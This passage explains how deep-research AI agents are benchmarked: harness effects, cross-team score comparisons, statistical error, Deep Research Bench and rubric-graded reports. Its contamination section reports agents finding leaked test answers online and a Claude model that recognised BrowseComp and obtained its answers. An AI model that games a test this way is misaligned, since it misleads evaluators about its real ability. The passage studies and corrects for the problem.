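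The last two rows are the most relevant to the choice between specialised and general models, because those two models are similar in size. The general model led by 12 points in Tongyi's harness, by 7 in CORE and by less than 1 in OpenResearcher's. Three teams, each using a different one of these harnesses, could have correctly reported a large advantage, a moderate one and a tie. The general model, Qwen3.8-27B, is much newer than the specialised one, so its lead isn't evidence against search training.

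Tongyi's model did worst with the tools it was trained to use, at least in this adapted version, and scored more than 14 points higher with either alternative. One likely reason is the length of the search results. In Tongyi's harness, a search returned about 15,000 tokens on average to this model, compared with fewer than 2,000 in the other two, and the model made only about 5 searches per question instead of about 20.

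The number of searches was therefore not equal. Equalising it would be hard, because the model decides when to stop and the harness influences that decision. CORE also had a second ranking model that the other two harnesses lacked. The results therefore support a claim about each harness as a whole. Vuong and colleagues had an obvious interest in their own harness winning.

They also tested how much each part of CORE contributes, using Tongyi's model. The model answered 4.58% of the questions without any tools, 62.61% with simple passage search, 70.84% with better snippets and 80.12% with the full harness. The low score without tools is reassuring, because BrowseComp's questions have been public since 2025 and a model could have learned the answers in training. But the team ran this check only on Tongyi's model. It would have been most useful for GPT-5.4, which scored almost 95%.

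Two further tests used much larger collections, of 6 million Wikipedia articles and 553 million web documents. The specialised model scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B in three of the six comparisons. Its largest lead was on the web documents in the CORE harness, where it scored 45.6% against 35.1%. That test had only 57 questions, so the lead was six correct answers, 26 against 20. The other two leads were five questions and three. These results are too weak to show that specialised models cope better with large collections, though it would be worth testing with more questions.

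Harnesses don't always change accuracy this much. *A^2E* (2026) reports results for nine harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on DeepSearchQA, a test that asks for complete sets of answers from many sources. Their success rates were fairly close, but their token use varied nearly tenfold, so a buyer could pay several times as much for about the same result. The harnesses in the Qualcomm test differed in how they searched and what they returned, which may be why accuracy varied more there.

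### Scores from different set-ups

Published tables often put numbers from different set-ups side by side. The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models from Abu Dhabi, has a column of BrowseComp scores:

| Model | BrowseComp score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 79.8 |
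| Jais-3-375B | 72.6 |

MiniMax's model scores higher than Qwen's in this table, but it may not be better at searching, because the harness differed between models. The report warns in its description of the method that the scores are therefore "not strictly comparable", but the table's caption doesn't repeat the warning. Harness effects in the Qualcomm test were 9 to 14 points, so the scores in the middle of this table are very weak evidence of which model is better.

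Using the same corpus doesn't make different teams' scores comparable. On BrowseComp-Plus, *Jais 3* reports 53.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, while Vuong and colleagues got between 77.7% and 87.1% from the same model on the same questions and documents. The Jais Team used a different retriever, different tools and a limit of 100 turns, and it isn't clear which of these accounts for the difference of at least 24 points.

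The Jais Team's 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.9% on this test, 19 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B. Even Qwen's score in the worst of the three Qualcomm harnesses would have put it about 6 points ahead of the Jais model. Jais might also have gained from a different harness, so the two reports don't settle which model is better. In both reports, the team's own system won. This needn't be due to dishonesty, since developers know how to get the best out of their own system and have less reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's.

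Independent testers often can't reproduce a developer's figure either. Under the shared protocol of *AgentCompass* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on DeepSearchQA. Possible reasons include different versions of the harness and adjustments to it for a particular test. A reader who compares one model's official score with another's independent score could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in ability.

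### When the test is on the web

A system searching the live web may find the test itself, a problem called search-time contamination. The system can then copy the answer to a hard research question instead of working it out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often it happens. They used six sets of medical questions, many of which exam-preparation sites have copied, and ran most of their experiments on Tongyi DeepResearch because they could inspect its full trajectories. They looked for three kinds of leak:

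- Search results that point to a site known to host tests or exam questions. The team checked web addresses against a list.
- A page that contains the question but not the answer. The team measured the longest stretch of text that the page and the question had in common.
- A page that contains both the question and its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged this, and on one set of questions that people had also labelled, it caught 83% of such leaks without a false alarm.

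All six question sets had leaks. The worst was MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. The system found leaked answers to about a quarter of its questions. The system's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one round later. Part of that increase comes from the scoring, which counted a round without a provisional answer as wrong.

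The team reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the system's score on 149 biology, medicine and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (24.83%) and its score on the 77 of those questions without any leak (20.78%).

This estimate is shaky because the team compared different questions, and those with leaks may have been easier. On MedMCQA, the set with the most leaked answers, the same comparison gives the opposite result: the system scored 90.2% on questions without a suspicious search result and 87.3% overall. In the Humanity's Last Exam set, the system found a leaked answer for only three questions. Those leaks could have added at most 2 points to its score, even if it would have got all three questions wrong without them.

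Leaks can be common without inflating a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added much. They would matter far more on a test that the model usually fails.

A better way to measure the effect is to block the leaking pages and run the same questions again. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp in some runs and obtained the test's answers. The model's revised system card, a report on its abilities and safety, lists 11 unintended solutions of any kind, not only those in which the model recognised the test, in the multi-agent version of BrowseComp. With the leaking pages blocked, the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score fell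 from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The loss was three questions out of 1,266, so leaks explain almost none of that score. But the correction depends on Anthropic noticing the leaks. In the single-agent version of the test, its first detector missed three cases that an improved one later caught. An outsider who sees only the final answers would be unlikely to find them.

### EvoBrowseComp

Blocking pages doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *EvoBrowseComp* by building questions from recent information. The test has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and every answer depends on something that became public after January 1, 2026. The team at Tencent plans to replace old questions each year.

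AI agents write the questions. One searches the web for recent facts and combines them into a question, a second removes facts that are unreliable or too well known, and a third looks for shortcuts that would let a model skip part of the search. People checked a sample of 400 questions, and about 88% passed every check on the facts, the wording and the answer. Other people attempted the questions without AI help and gave up on 78% of them after two hours.

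Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 12 models tested in English, with 46.2% when it could use search tools and 9.0% when it could not. It answered a few questions from memory or by guessing, but most of its score depended on searching. All 12 models, none of them from OpenAI or Google, had the same two tools, a context window of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 40 tool calls. The scores are averages over three runs.

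Models scored much lower here than on BrowseComp. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 69.0% on BrowseComp and 42.0% on the English questions. The 27-point gap could come from memorised BrowseComp answers, harder new questions, or different test conditions, since the model's developer reported the BrowseComp figure using its own set-up.

EvoBrowseComp also shows that an equal limit can be unequal in its effects. The team ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the English questions at three reasoning settings:

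| Setting | Correct answers | Questions on which it exceeded 40 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| High | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| Maximum | 16.5% | 75.5% |

At its maximum setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept searching until it reached the limit, and it scored less than half as much as at its high setting. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit on only 26.2% of questions. The main results use the maximum setting for every model, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score there is well below what it could have been.

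Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is for. Someone who pays for every search may want a limit of 40 and a model that can work within it, while someone with a difficult question and plenty of time wants to know which model eventually finds the answer. Testing each model at several limits would give both people the information they need.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with everything equal, a system can score higher because the test happened to include questions that suited it. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of similar questions:

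SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a system that answers half of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus correctly, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 830), or about 1.7 percentage points. With the same accuracy on 66 questions, it is about 6.2 points.

A score will usually fall within two standard errors of the system's true level. The difference between two systems' scores varies more than either score alone, because chance affects both. The last column below shows roughly how large a gap must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two equally good systems would differ by more than that only about once in 20 tests.

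| Number of questions | Standard error at 50% correct (points) | Gap needed between two systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 6.6 | 18 |
| 66 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 830 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1,266 | 1.4 | 4 |

On this measure, Claude Opus 4.8's first place on EvoBrowseComp is not secure, since Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.4 points behind on 400 questions. The 12-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Tongyi's model in Tongyi's harness is far too large to be luck. But the standard error only accounts for chance in which questions were chosen. If one system has a better harness, adding more questions will make the estimate of its lead more precise without removing the harness's effect.

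The gaps in the table are somewhat too strict when both systems answer the same questions, as they usually do. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. What counts is *b*, the number that only the first system got right, and *c*, the number that only the second did. The standard error of the difference is then

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

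Suppose that on 830 questions the first system alone is right on 60 and the second alone on 40. The first leads by 20 questions, or 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is borderline evidence that it is better. If the tester had treated the two scores as unrelated and both were near 50%, the standard error would have been about 2.5 points, and the same lead would not have counted as evidence. The better calculation needs the results for each question, and most tables give only the totals.

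A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and not on the next. Averaging over several runs reduces that variation but doesn't make up for having few questions. The Jais Team ran BrowseComp-Plus once per model and treats differences of less than one point as ties. With 830 questions, even a two-point difference could easily be a tie.

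## Comparing systems on questions with one checkable answer

In May 2025, FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI-assisted research, tested four companies' deep research products and their ordinary chatbots with search on the same tasks. OpenAI's and Perplexity's chatbots did better than their deep research products, while Google's and, barely, Anthropic's deep research products did better than their chatbots. Newer versions have since replaced all of these systems, but few other tests have compared the two kinds of product so directly. Most later comparisons rely on BrowseComp scores that developers publish themselves, and by September 2026 the best general models were answering more than 90% of BrowseComp's questions.

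### The tasks in Deep Research Bench

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes FutureSearch's set of 89 tasks, for which skilled people had worked out the answers beforehand. (DeepResearch Bench, mentioned in the training results above, is a different test that asks for long reports.) About 40% of the tasks came from FutureSearch's work for clients. Another 25% asked systems to reproduce published research with the original page blocked. The team created the rest.

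| Kind of task | Number | Example | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number | 18 | Class II recalls of medical devices in the US | Right or wrong, with a reliable source |
| Find a dataset | 12 | US stock market flotations per year, 1980–2024 | Share of the required datasets found |
| Find the original source | 11 | A news claim about clicks on phishing links | Right or wrong |
| Check a claim | 12 | A ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Closeness to a human analyst's probability |
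| Derive a number | 10 | Chess.com accounts of titled players closed in 2024 | Right or wrong |
| Gather evidence | 9 | How hard the problems in a mathematics test are | Share of the key items found |
| List every case | 10 | Working satellites hit in accidental collisions | F1 or recall |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs, 2019–2023 | F1 or recall |

Recall is the share of the correct items that the system found, and precision is the share of its items that are correct. F1 combines the two:

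F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system has to list the four Fields medallists of 2014 and returns three of them plus two other people. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67.

For the claims, the score compares the system's probability, *a*, with the analyst's, *h*:

score = 1 − |*a* − *h*| / max(*h*, 1 − *h*)

This formula gives substantial credit for guesses. If the analyst's figure is 10% and the system answers 50%, the system still scores 0.56, and a system that always answered 50% would never score below 0.5. That may be why searching hardly helped on these tasks, where models averaged 0.61 with no tools and 0.62 with the live web.

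### A frozen web for the models

FutureSearch wanted to test later models under the same conditions, so it built RetroSearch, an imitation of Google that returns only saved pages. When a model sends a query, RetroSearch runs it on the live web, drops every result it has no saved copy of, writes new snippets for the rest, and returns them in Google's format. The team had saved about 10,000 to 110,000 pages for a typical task, depending on the type of task. The order of the results still comes from the live search, so the conditions aren't completely fixed.

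Eleven models took part, counting two of them twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. All used the same simple ReAct harness, with a search tool, a page reader and a limit of 50 actions. Each attempted every task twice on the live web and twice on the frozen one. These are seven of the eleven:

| Model | Live web | Frozen web |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 0.49 | 0.44 |
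| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Nine of the eleven models scored lower on the frozen web, so missing useful pages may have affected scores more than missing misleading ones. The team had worried that the frozen web might be too easy, because it is simpler to predict and save the pages that lead to the right answer than to predict all the pages that could mislead a model.

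Bosse and colleagues estimate that even a perfect system would score about 0.8, because some answers are matters of judgement and some are scored wrongly. They think a capable researcher with plenty of time would reach that score. Over a year of progress, scores rose from 0.27 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.51 for o3, closing about 45% of the gap between the models and such a researcher.

### Research modes against ordinary search

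FutureSearch couldn't connect commercial products to its frozen web, so staff typed the tasks into eleven products by hand and let them search the live web. They had to leave out the 23 tasks that depended on blocking a page. Each product attempted the remaining 66 tasks once. When OpenAI's Deep Research asked its usual clarifying question, staff replied "You decide."

The eleven products included four pairs from the same company. The table combines the paper's findings with those in FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM-assisted web research* (2025).

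| Company | Ordinary search | Research mode | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT with o3 | Deep Research (based on o3) | Ordinary search, noticeably |
| Perplexity | Perplexity Pro | Perplexity Deep Research | Ordinary search, noticeably |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | Gemini Deep Research | Research mode, noticeably |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 with search | Claude Research | Research mode, by less than the margin of noise |

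ChatGPT with o3 did best of the eleven systems. Staff noticed that it often rechecked what it had found before answering, which may be why it did well on almost every kind of task. Bosse and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's extra training for Deep Research added little on questions with clear criteria for success. They suggested that people who preferred Deep Research may have wanted its longer background reading more than greater accuracy.

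The OpenAI pair doesn't settle whether search training helps, although both products used a form of o3. Deep Research ran on an early version and ChatGPT on the finished model, and Bosse and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had trained the ordinary o3 to use its search tool too. The result is therefore only weak evidence that search training doesn't help, though it is good evidence that choosing the slower mode didn't improve accuracy on these tasks.

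Harnesses complicate the other results too. o3 did better in ChatGPT than in FutureSearch's harness, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in FutureSearch's harness than in the Claude app. The app apparently couldn't read PDFs at the time, and some tasks needed them.

The tasks may also have been too short to reveal a research mode's strengths. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) defines deep research as work that typically takes at least ten queries, 20 separate pieces of information and some real reasoning. FutureSearch's model agents averaged 5 to 15 rounds, counting both queries and opened pages.

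The test is also small, with only 66 tasks. If every task were scored simply right or wrong, two equally good products could differ by up to about 17 points through luck alone. Partial credit reduces that somewhat, but attempting each task only once adds noise. Converting the answers into a standard format caused further errors. One product found 19 pages but listed only 17 of them in the final version. Gemini Deep Research couldn't produce the format, so the team exported its reports and had another Gemini model convert them.

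FutureSearch recommended ordinary search as a rule of thumb. Ordinary search did better in two of the four pairs and worse in the other two, which doesn't support a general rule about accuracy. Its other reasons are stronger: ordinary search was usually faster, its answers were easier to read, and the user could ask a follow-up question without waiting for another long report.

### What the models did wrong

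Bosse and colleagues also looked for mistakes in 16 to 32 trajectories from each of six models. They had o3 judge one step at a time, because it missed most problems when asked to list every problem in a whole trajectory. They considered o3 reliable enough to detect three kinds of mistake: inventing a detail in a query, repeating an action the model had already tried, and forgetting something it had already found.

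| Model | Invented a detail (% of steps) | Repeated an action (% of steps) | Forgot information (% of steps) | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 13.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 1.4 | 23.6 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
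| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 14.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo forgot something between four and five times per attempt on average, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so about once. Extended reasoning seems to have made Claude forget less but repeat itself more. DeepSeek-R1 rarely repeated an action, but it also gave up after about four steps.

Of the three mistakes, forgetting was the best predictor of a low score. But all three together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores, so most failures had other causes, such as accepting a poor answer. In one case, o3 had to find the most reliable figure available and chose a poor one, although its second search result was a much better source.

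Most failures would also have been hard to spot from the final answer alone. Asked about tasks that require finding a number, FutureSearch said its rough impression was that the model gave an incorrect figure in 70% to 80% of failures and reported that it had not found the number in the rest.

### The leaderboard in 2026

FutureSearch (2026) has since expanded the test to 169 tasks. Its leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, covers general models run in FutureSearch's own harness, but no commercial products. It therefore can't show whether ordinary search still beats OpenAI's or Perplexity's research mode.

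| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 0.553 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.549 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.540 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 0.502 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 0.498 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.496 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.481 | 0.39 |
| o3 | 0.452 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.351 | 0.14 |

The first three systems scored too close together to rank with only 169 tasks. Spending more didn't reliably improve the score. GPT-5 cost over 50% more on its high setting than on its low one and scored slightly lower, while Gemini 3 Flash came within 6 points of the leader at about a fifth of the cost.

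Progress on this test has been slow. The best score is 10 points above that of o3, a model from April 2025. On BrowseComp, general models improved by about 40 points over a similar period.

### BrowseComp scores since GPT-5

OpenAI reported 54.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 65.8% for GPT-5.2 that December. In 2026, GPT-5.4 reached 82.7% in March, GPT-5.5 reached 84.4% in April, and GPT-6 Astra reached 91.5% in September. The share of questions that OpenAI's best single model got wrong fell from 45% to under 9% in the 13 months from August 2025.

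Leaked answers probably explain little of this rise, since Anthropic reports that correcting for them lowered Claude Opus 4.6's single-agent score by only 0.24 points. Models may still have learned some answers in training.

Steel.dev (2026), a site that collects published results, listed these among the leading systems in October 2026. The developers measured the scores themselves.

| System | Kind | Score (%) | Date | Set-up |
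|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 91.5 | Sept 2026 | One agent, best result at any reasoning setting |
| Kimi K3 | General | 91.2 | July 2026 | Shortens its record at 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 90.8 | July 2026 | One agent, up to 10 million tokens per question |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 90.4 | July 2026 | One agent |
| MiroThinker-H1 | Search-specialised | 88.2 | March 2026 | Closed system that checks its own work |
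| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 85.9 | Feb 2026 | Search, browsing and Python |
| AREX-2 (27B) | Search-specialised | 84.0 | Sept 2026 | Up to 1,500 rounds |
| Agents-A1 (35B) | Search-specialised | 75.5 | June 2026 | Search, page reading and code |
| Traverse-35B | Search-specialised | 72.8 | Sept 2026 | Up to 512 rounds, with "Discard All" |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state of the art in browsing. The model leads Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by about four questions out of 1,266. At this level of accuracy, luck could plausibly explain a gap of up to 2 percentage points, so the top four systems are statistically tied.

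The leading entries don't include newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses a different search test, WANDR, and reports scores of 82.1% for the new model and 72.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, but none for any OpenAI or Google model. Developers have good reason to move to harder tests when BrowseComp scores are above 90%, but buyers then have no common figure for the newest models.

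Using several agents at once raises the scores further. In a table by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. Steel.dev uses Mythos 5's single-agent score and ranks it joint ninth, behind a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that scored 92.2% with four agents. Mythos 5's multi-agent score would have put it first.

The search service matters too. An older edition of the same list, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* (2026), includes a test by Parallel, a company that sells web search to developers. Parallel ran GPT-5.4 in one harness with a limit of 25 tool calls and changed only the search service. The model scored 53% and 51% with Parallel's two services, 42% with Tavily's and 40% with Exa's. Parallel was comparing its own services with competitors', so the ranking deserves some suspicion. Its best result was about 30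 points below the 82.7% that OpenAI reported for the same model at a very high reasoning setting.

### When a good BrowseComp score misleads

FutureSearch's leaderboard and BrowseComp rank some models differently. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 by 28 points on BrowseComp, but on FutureSearch's tasks, with both models on the low setting, it scored 0.351 to GPT-5's 0.496. OpenAI used a much higher setting for GPT-5.4's BrowseComp score, which could account for much of the reversal. Someone who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 because of its BrowseComp score, then ran it on the low setting, might have ended up with worse research.

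The tests also reward different skills. A BrowseComp question contains many clues, so a model can usually confirm the right candidate by checking it against them. In FutureSearch's tasks, the model often finds several plausible figures from sources of different quality, and has to judge which to trust and when it has searched enough. Many everyday research questions are more like FutureSearch's tasks.

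A model can score higher than another and still hallucinate more. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 on BrowseComp by 90.8% to 88.0%, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucinations.

DeepSearchQA, unlike BrowseComp, tests whether a system can recognise when a list is complete. The system has to find every item that fits and leave out those that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% on DeepSearchQA and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 89.1%, according to All Things How, a technology advice site. Opus 4.7 also scored lower on BrowseComp, at 79.3% compared with 83.7% for Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 has since reached 95.0% on DeepSearchQA.

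These are F1 scores, which make lists look more complete than they are. If a correct list has 20 items and a system returns 19 of them plus one wrong item, its precision, recall and F1 are all 95%. A system could average 95% this way without getting any list entirely right. For someone who needs every supplier or every clinical trial, the share of lists that were entirely correct is a more useful measure.

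Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 are all general models, so these scores can't show how specialised models compare with general ones. The Qualcomm test on BrowseComp-Plus is better evidence for that, because both kinds of model had the same questions and tools.

### Equal size, equal cost or best available

Among models of equal size, the specialised ones do better if they started from the same base model. Steel.dev's list includes BrowseComp scores for the general models from which three of them came:

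| Base model | Its score (%) | Search-specialised model | Its score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.0 | SearchArt-27B | 70.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.0 | Traverse-35B | 72.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.0 | Agents-A1 | 75.5 | 14.5 |

The harnesses differed, and a harness can produce gains of this size without any training. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 69.0% to 78.6% when its developer switched its context management to "Discard All". Similar techniques raised GLM-4.7, another general model, from 52.0% to 67.5%. Traverse also used "Discard All", which may account for some of its 11.8 points. Still, all three comparisons agree in direction with Ai2's before-and-after test of DR Tulu 2, so much of the advantage is likely real.

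The specialists' lead doesn't last long, however. In the Qualcomm test, a newer general model, Qwen3.8-27B, beat an older specialist of about the same size. Developers can respond by building a new specialist from the newer general model, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did with AREX-2, which started from Qwen3.8-27B. Anyone can download AREX-2, and its score of 84.0% is level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two general models from that spring.

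Extra search training seems to add less to a model that already searches well. OpenAI's original deep research model scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, even with training on similar tasks. The smaller o4-mini also scored 51.5%, and the ordinary o3 scored 49.7% with browsing and Python. Deep research's 1.8-point lead over o3 could easily be due to chance, which agrees with what FutureSearch found when it compared the two products.

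Ignoring cost, the general models score highest. GPT-6 Astra's 3.3-point lead over MiroThinker-H1 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the two used different harnesses and came out six months apart. When MiroThinker-H1 appeared in March 2026, it outscored GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 89.3%. Outsiders also don't know exactly which models MiroThinker-H1 contains, so they can't tell from its score what search training contributed.

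Developers rarely publish what a BrowseComp answer cost them, so there is no clear winner at equal cost. The token and round limits they set show how expensive a hard question can become. Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question, which would cost $50 at its list price if all of them were input, before any discount for text it had already processed. AREX-2 could take 1,500 rounds. If every round were a search at Perplexity's price of $5 per 1,000, the searches would cost $7.50, and running the model would add to that. Most questions would need far less with either system.

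Exa is an exception. It reported 74.0% at about 50 cents a question for a service that combines several models with its own search. A buyer could compare candidates fairly by giving each one 50 cents per question, including search fees and computing time, and counting the correct answers. Small specialised models might do well under this limit because they are cheap to run for many rounds. Cheap general models might also do well. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, came close to the leaders on FutureSearch's tasks for 10 cents.

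## Comparing systems on long research reports

BrowseComp's questions and most of FutureSearch's tasks have known answers that testers can check results against. People who wait half an hour for a deep research product usually want a report, which has no single correct version. Suppose someone asks why the Fields Medal has an age limit and how the limit has affected who wins. Two good reports might share few facts, because one follows the history of the prize and the other looks at mathematicians' careers. A report can be accurate in every sentence but leave out half of what the reader needed, or cover everything but cite pages that don't support it. Testers therefore measure several qualities, and the system that does best on one may do badly on another.

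### Rubrics and model judges

Most testers define a good report with a rubric and have a model check the report against each item. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example from Tencent, with 203 research tasks from work and everyday life and 4,014 expert-written rubric items.

One of these tasks asks for papers on growing winter wheat in ridges or raised beds. Tencent's model Hy4 Preview passed an item about search terms, because it had combined "winter wheat" with phrases such as "ridge-furrow". It failed an item that allows only studies of winter wheat, because one paper on its list had "spring wheat" in the title. The report passed 11 of the 15 items but scored only 57.5%, because the items it failed carried more weight. The score for a task is

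score = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight that the experts gave item *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the judge passes the report on that item and 0 if not.

To choose a judge, the team had experts label 402 items and compared their labels with those of four models in 11 configurations. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts on 84% of items. The experts had at first disagreed with each other on 65 items (16%), so some were hard even for experts to judge. A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of items, but agreed with the experts on only 76%.

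Many of these errors cancel out when a tester compares whole systems. People ranked reports from seven systems on 30 of the tasks, and the team compared that ranking with the judge's using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Four systems had the same rank on both lists, two differed by one place and one differed by two. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 6 / (7 × 48), or 0.89.

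Model judges have more trouble with general qualities than with specific facts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) had models and finance experts grade reports from poor to excellent on qualities such as analytical depth. GPT-5's grading matched the experts' for 80% of the pairs of reports they compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 54% and Claude Sonnet 4's for 31%. A model judge's score is of little use unless the testers have checked that judge on the same kind of question.

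### How DRBench Pro builds its questions

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures in detail how much of a topic a report covers. Its test has 144 cases and 44,102 individual items, called rubrics. This is about 306 per case, compared with 20 in LifeSearch.

The items come from Wikipedia. The software starts from an article, such as the one on roguelikes, a genre of computer games set in randomly generated dungeons. Claude Opus 4.8 picks 50 articles linked from the starting article, then up to five linked from each of those 50, then up to five linked from each article picked in the second step. This produces a tree of related topics. The model then selects three groups of ten branches, and each group becomes a case.

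For each link in a case, Claude writes an item to check whether the report states how the two topics are related. It also writes a research question about the general subject that doesn't name the linked topics. The roguelike question, for example, is how the genre formed and how the hardware of the time shaped it. The tested systems see only the research question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro grades whether the report satisfies each item fully, partly or not at all, and only fully satisfied items count. On 3,695 items that people had also labelled, its grades closely matched theirs, with an average F1 of 0.89. It had done much worse at grading finance reports, where the questions were vaguer.

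### Breadth and depth

A report that briefly mentions all ten branches may satisfy as many items as one that explores three of them thoroughly. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate two scores, starting from the leaves of the tree and working up.

Let *x* be 1 if the report covers an item and 0 if it doesn't. At the end of a chain, where no further links follow, breadth *B* and depth *D* both equal *x*. Further up the tree,

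*B* = 0.6*x* + 0.4 × (average breadth of the items below)

*D* = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d* × (0.75 + 0.25*x*)

where *d* is a weighted average of the depth of the items below. The best-covered item has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. The last bracket reduces the credit for what lies further down when the report has skipped the connecting link.

One chain in the roguelike case runs from the 1978 game Beneath Apple Manor to procedural generation, the software technique that created its levels, and from there to the seed numbers from which such software starts. The report by OpenAI's o3-deep-research covered the game and the technique but not the seeds. If this chain were a whole branch, the calculation would be:

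| Item | Covered? | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed numbers | No | 0 | 0 |
| Procedural generation | Yes | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 |
| Beneath Apple Manor | Yes | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.44 |

Missing the last item costs much more in depth than in breadth.

The breadth of the whole case is the plain average of its ten branches. Depth uses the halving weights again, so the best branch determines about half of the depth score and the best three almost 90%. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, √(*B* × *D*), which is low if either is low.

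Two reports with similar overall scores can be very different, as in the case on Lew Grade, a British television and film producer. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored 27.33 for breadth and 55.19 for depth, while xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54.48 and 29.82. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two scores, which was about 38.8 for Perplexity and 40.3 for Grok. A reader new to Grade's career would probably prefer Grok's report, while someone who already knew the outline might learn more from Perplexity's.

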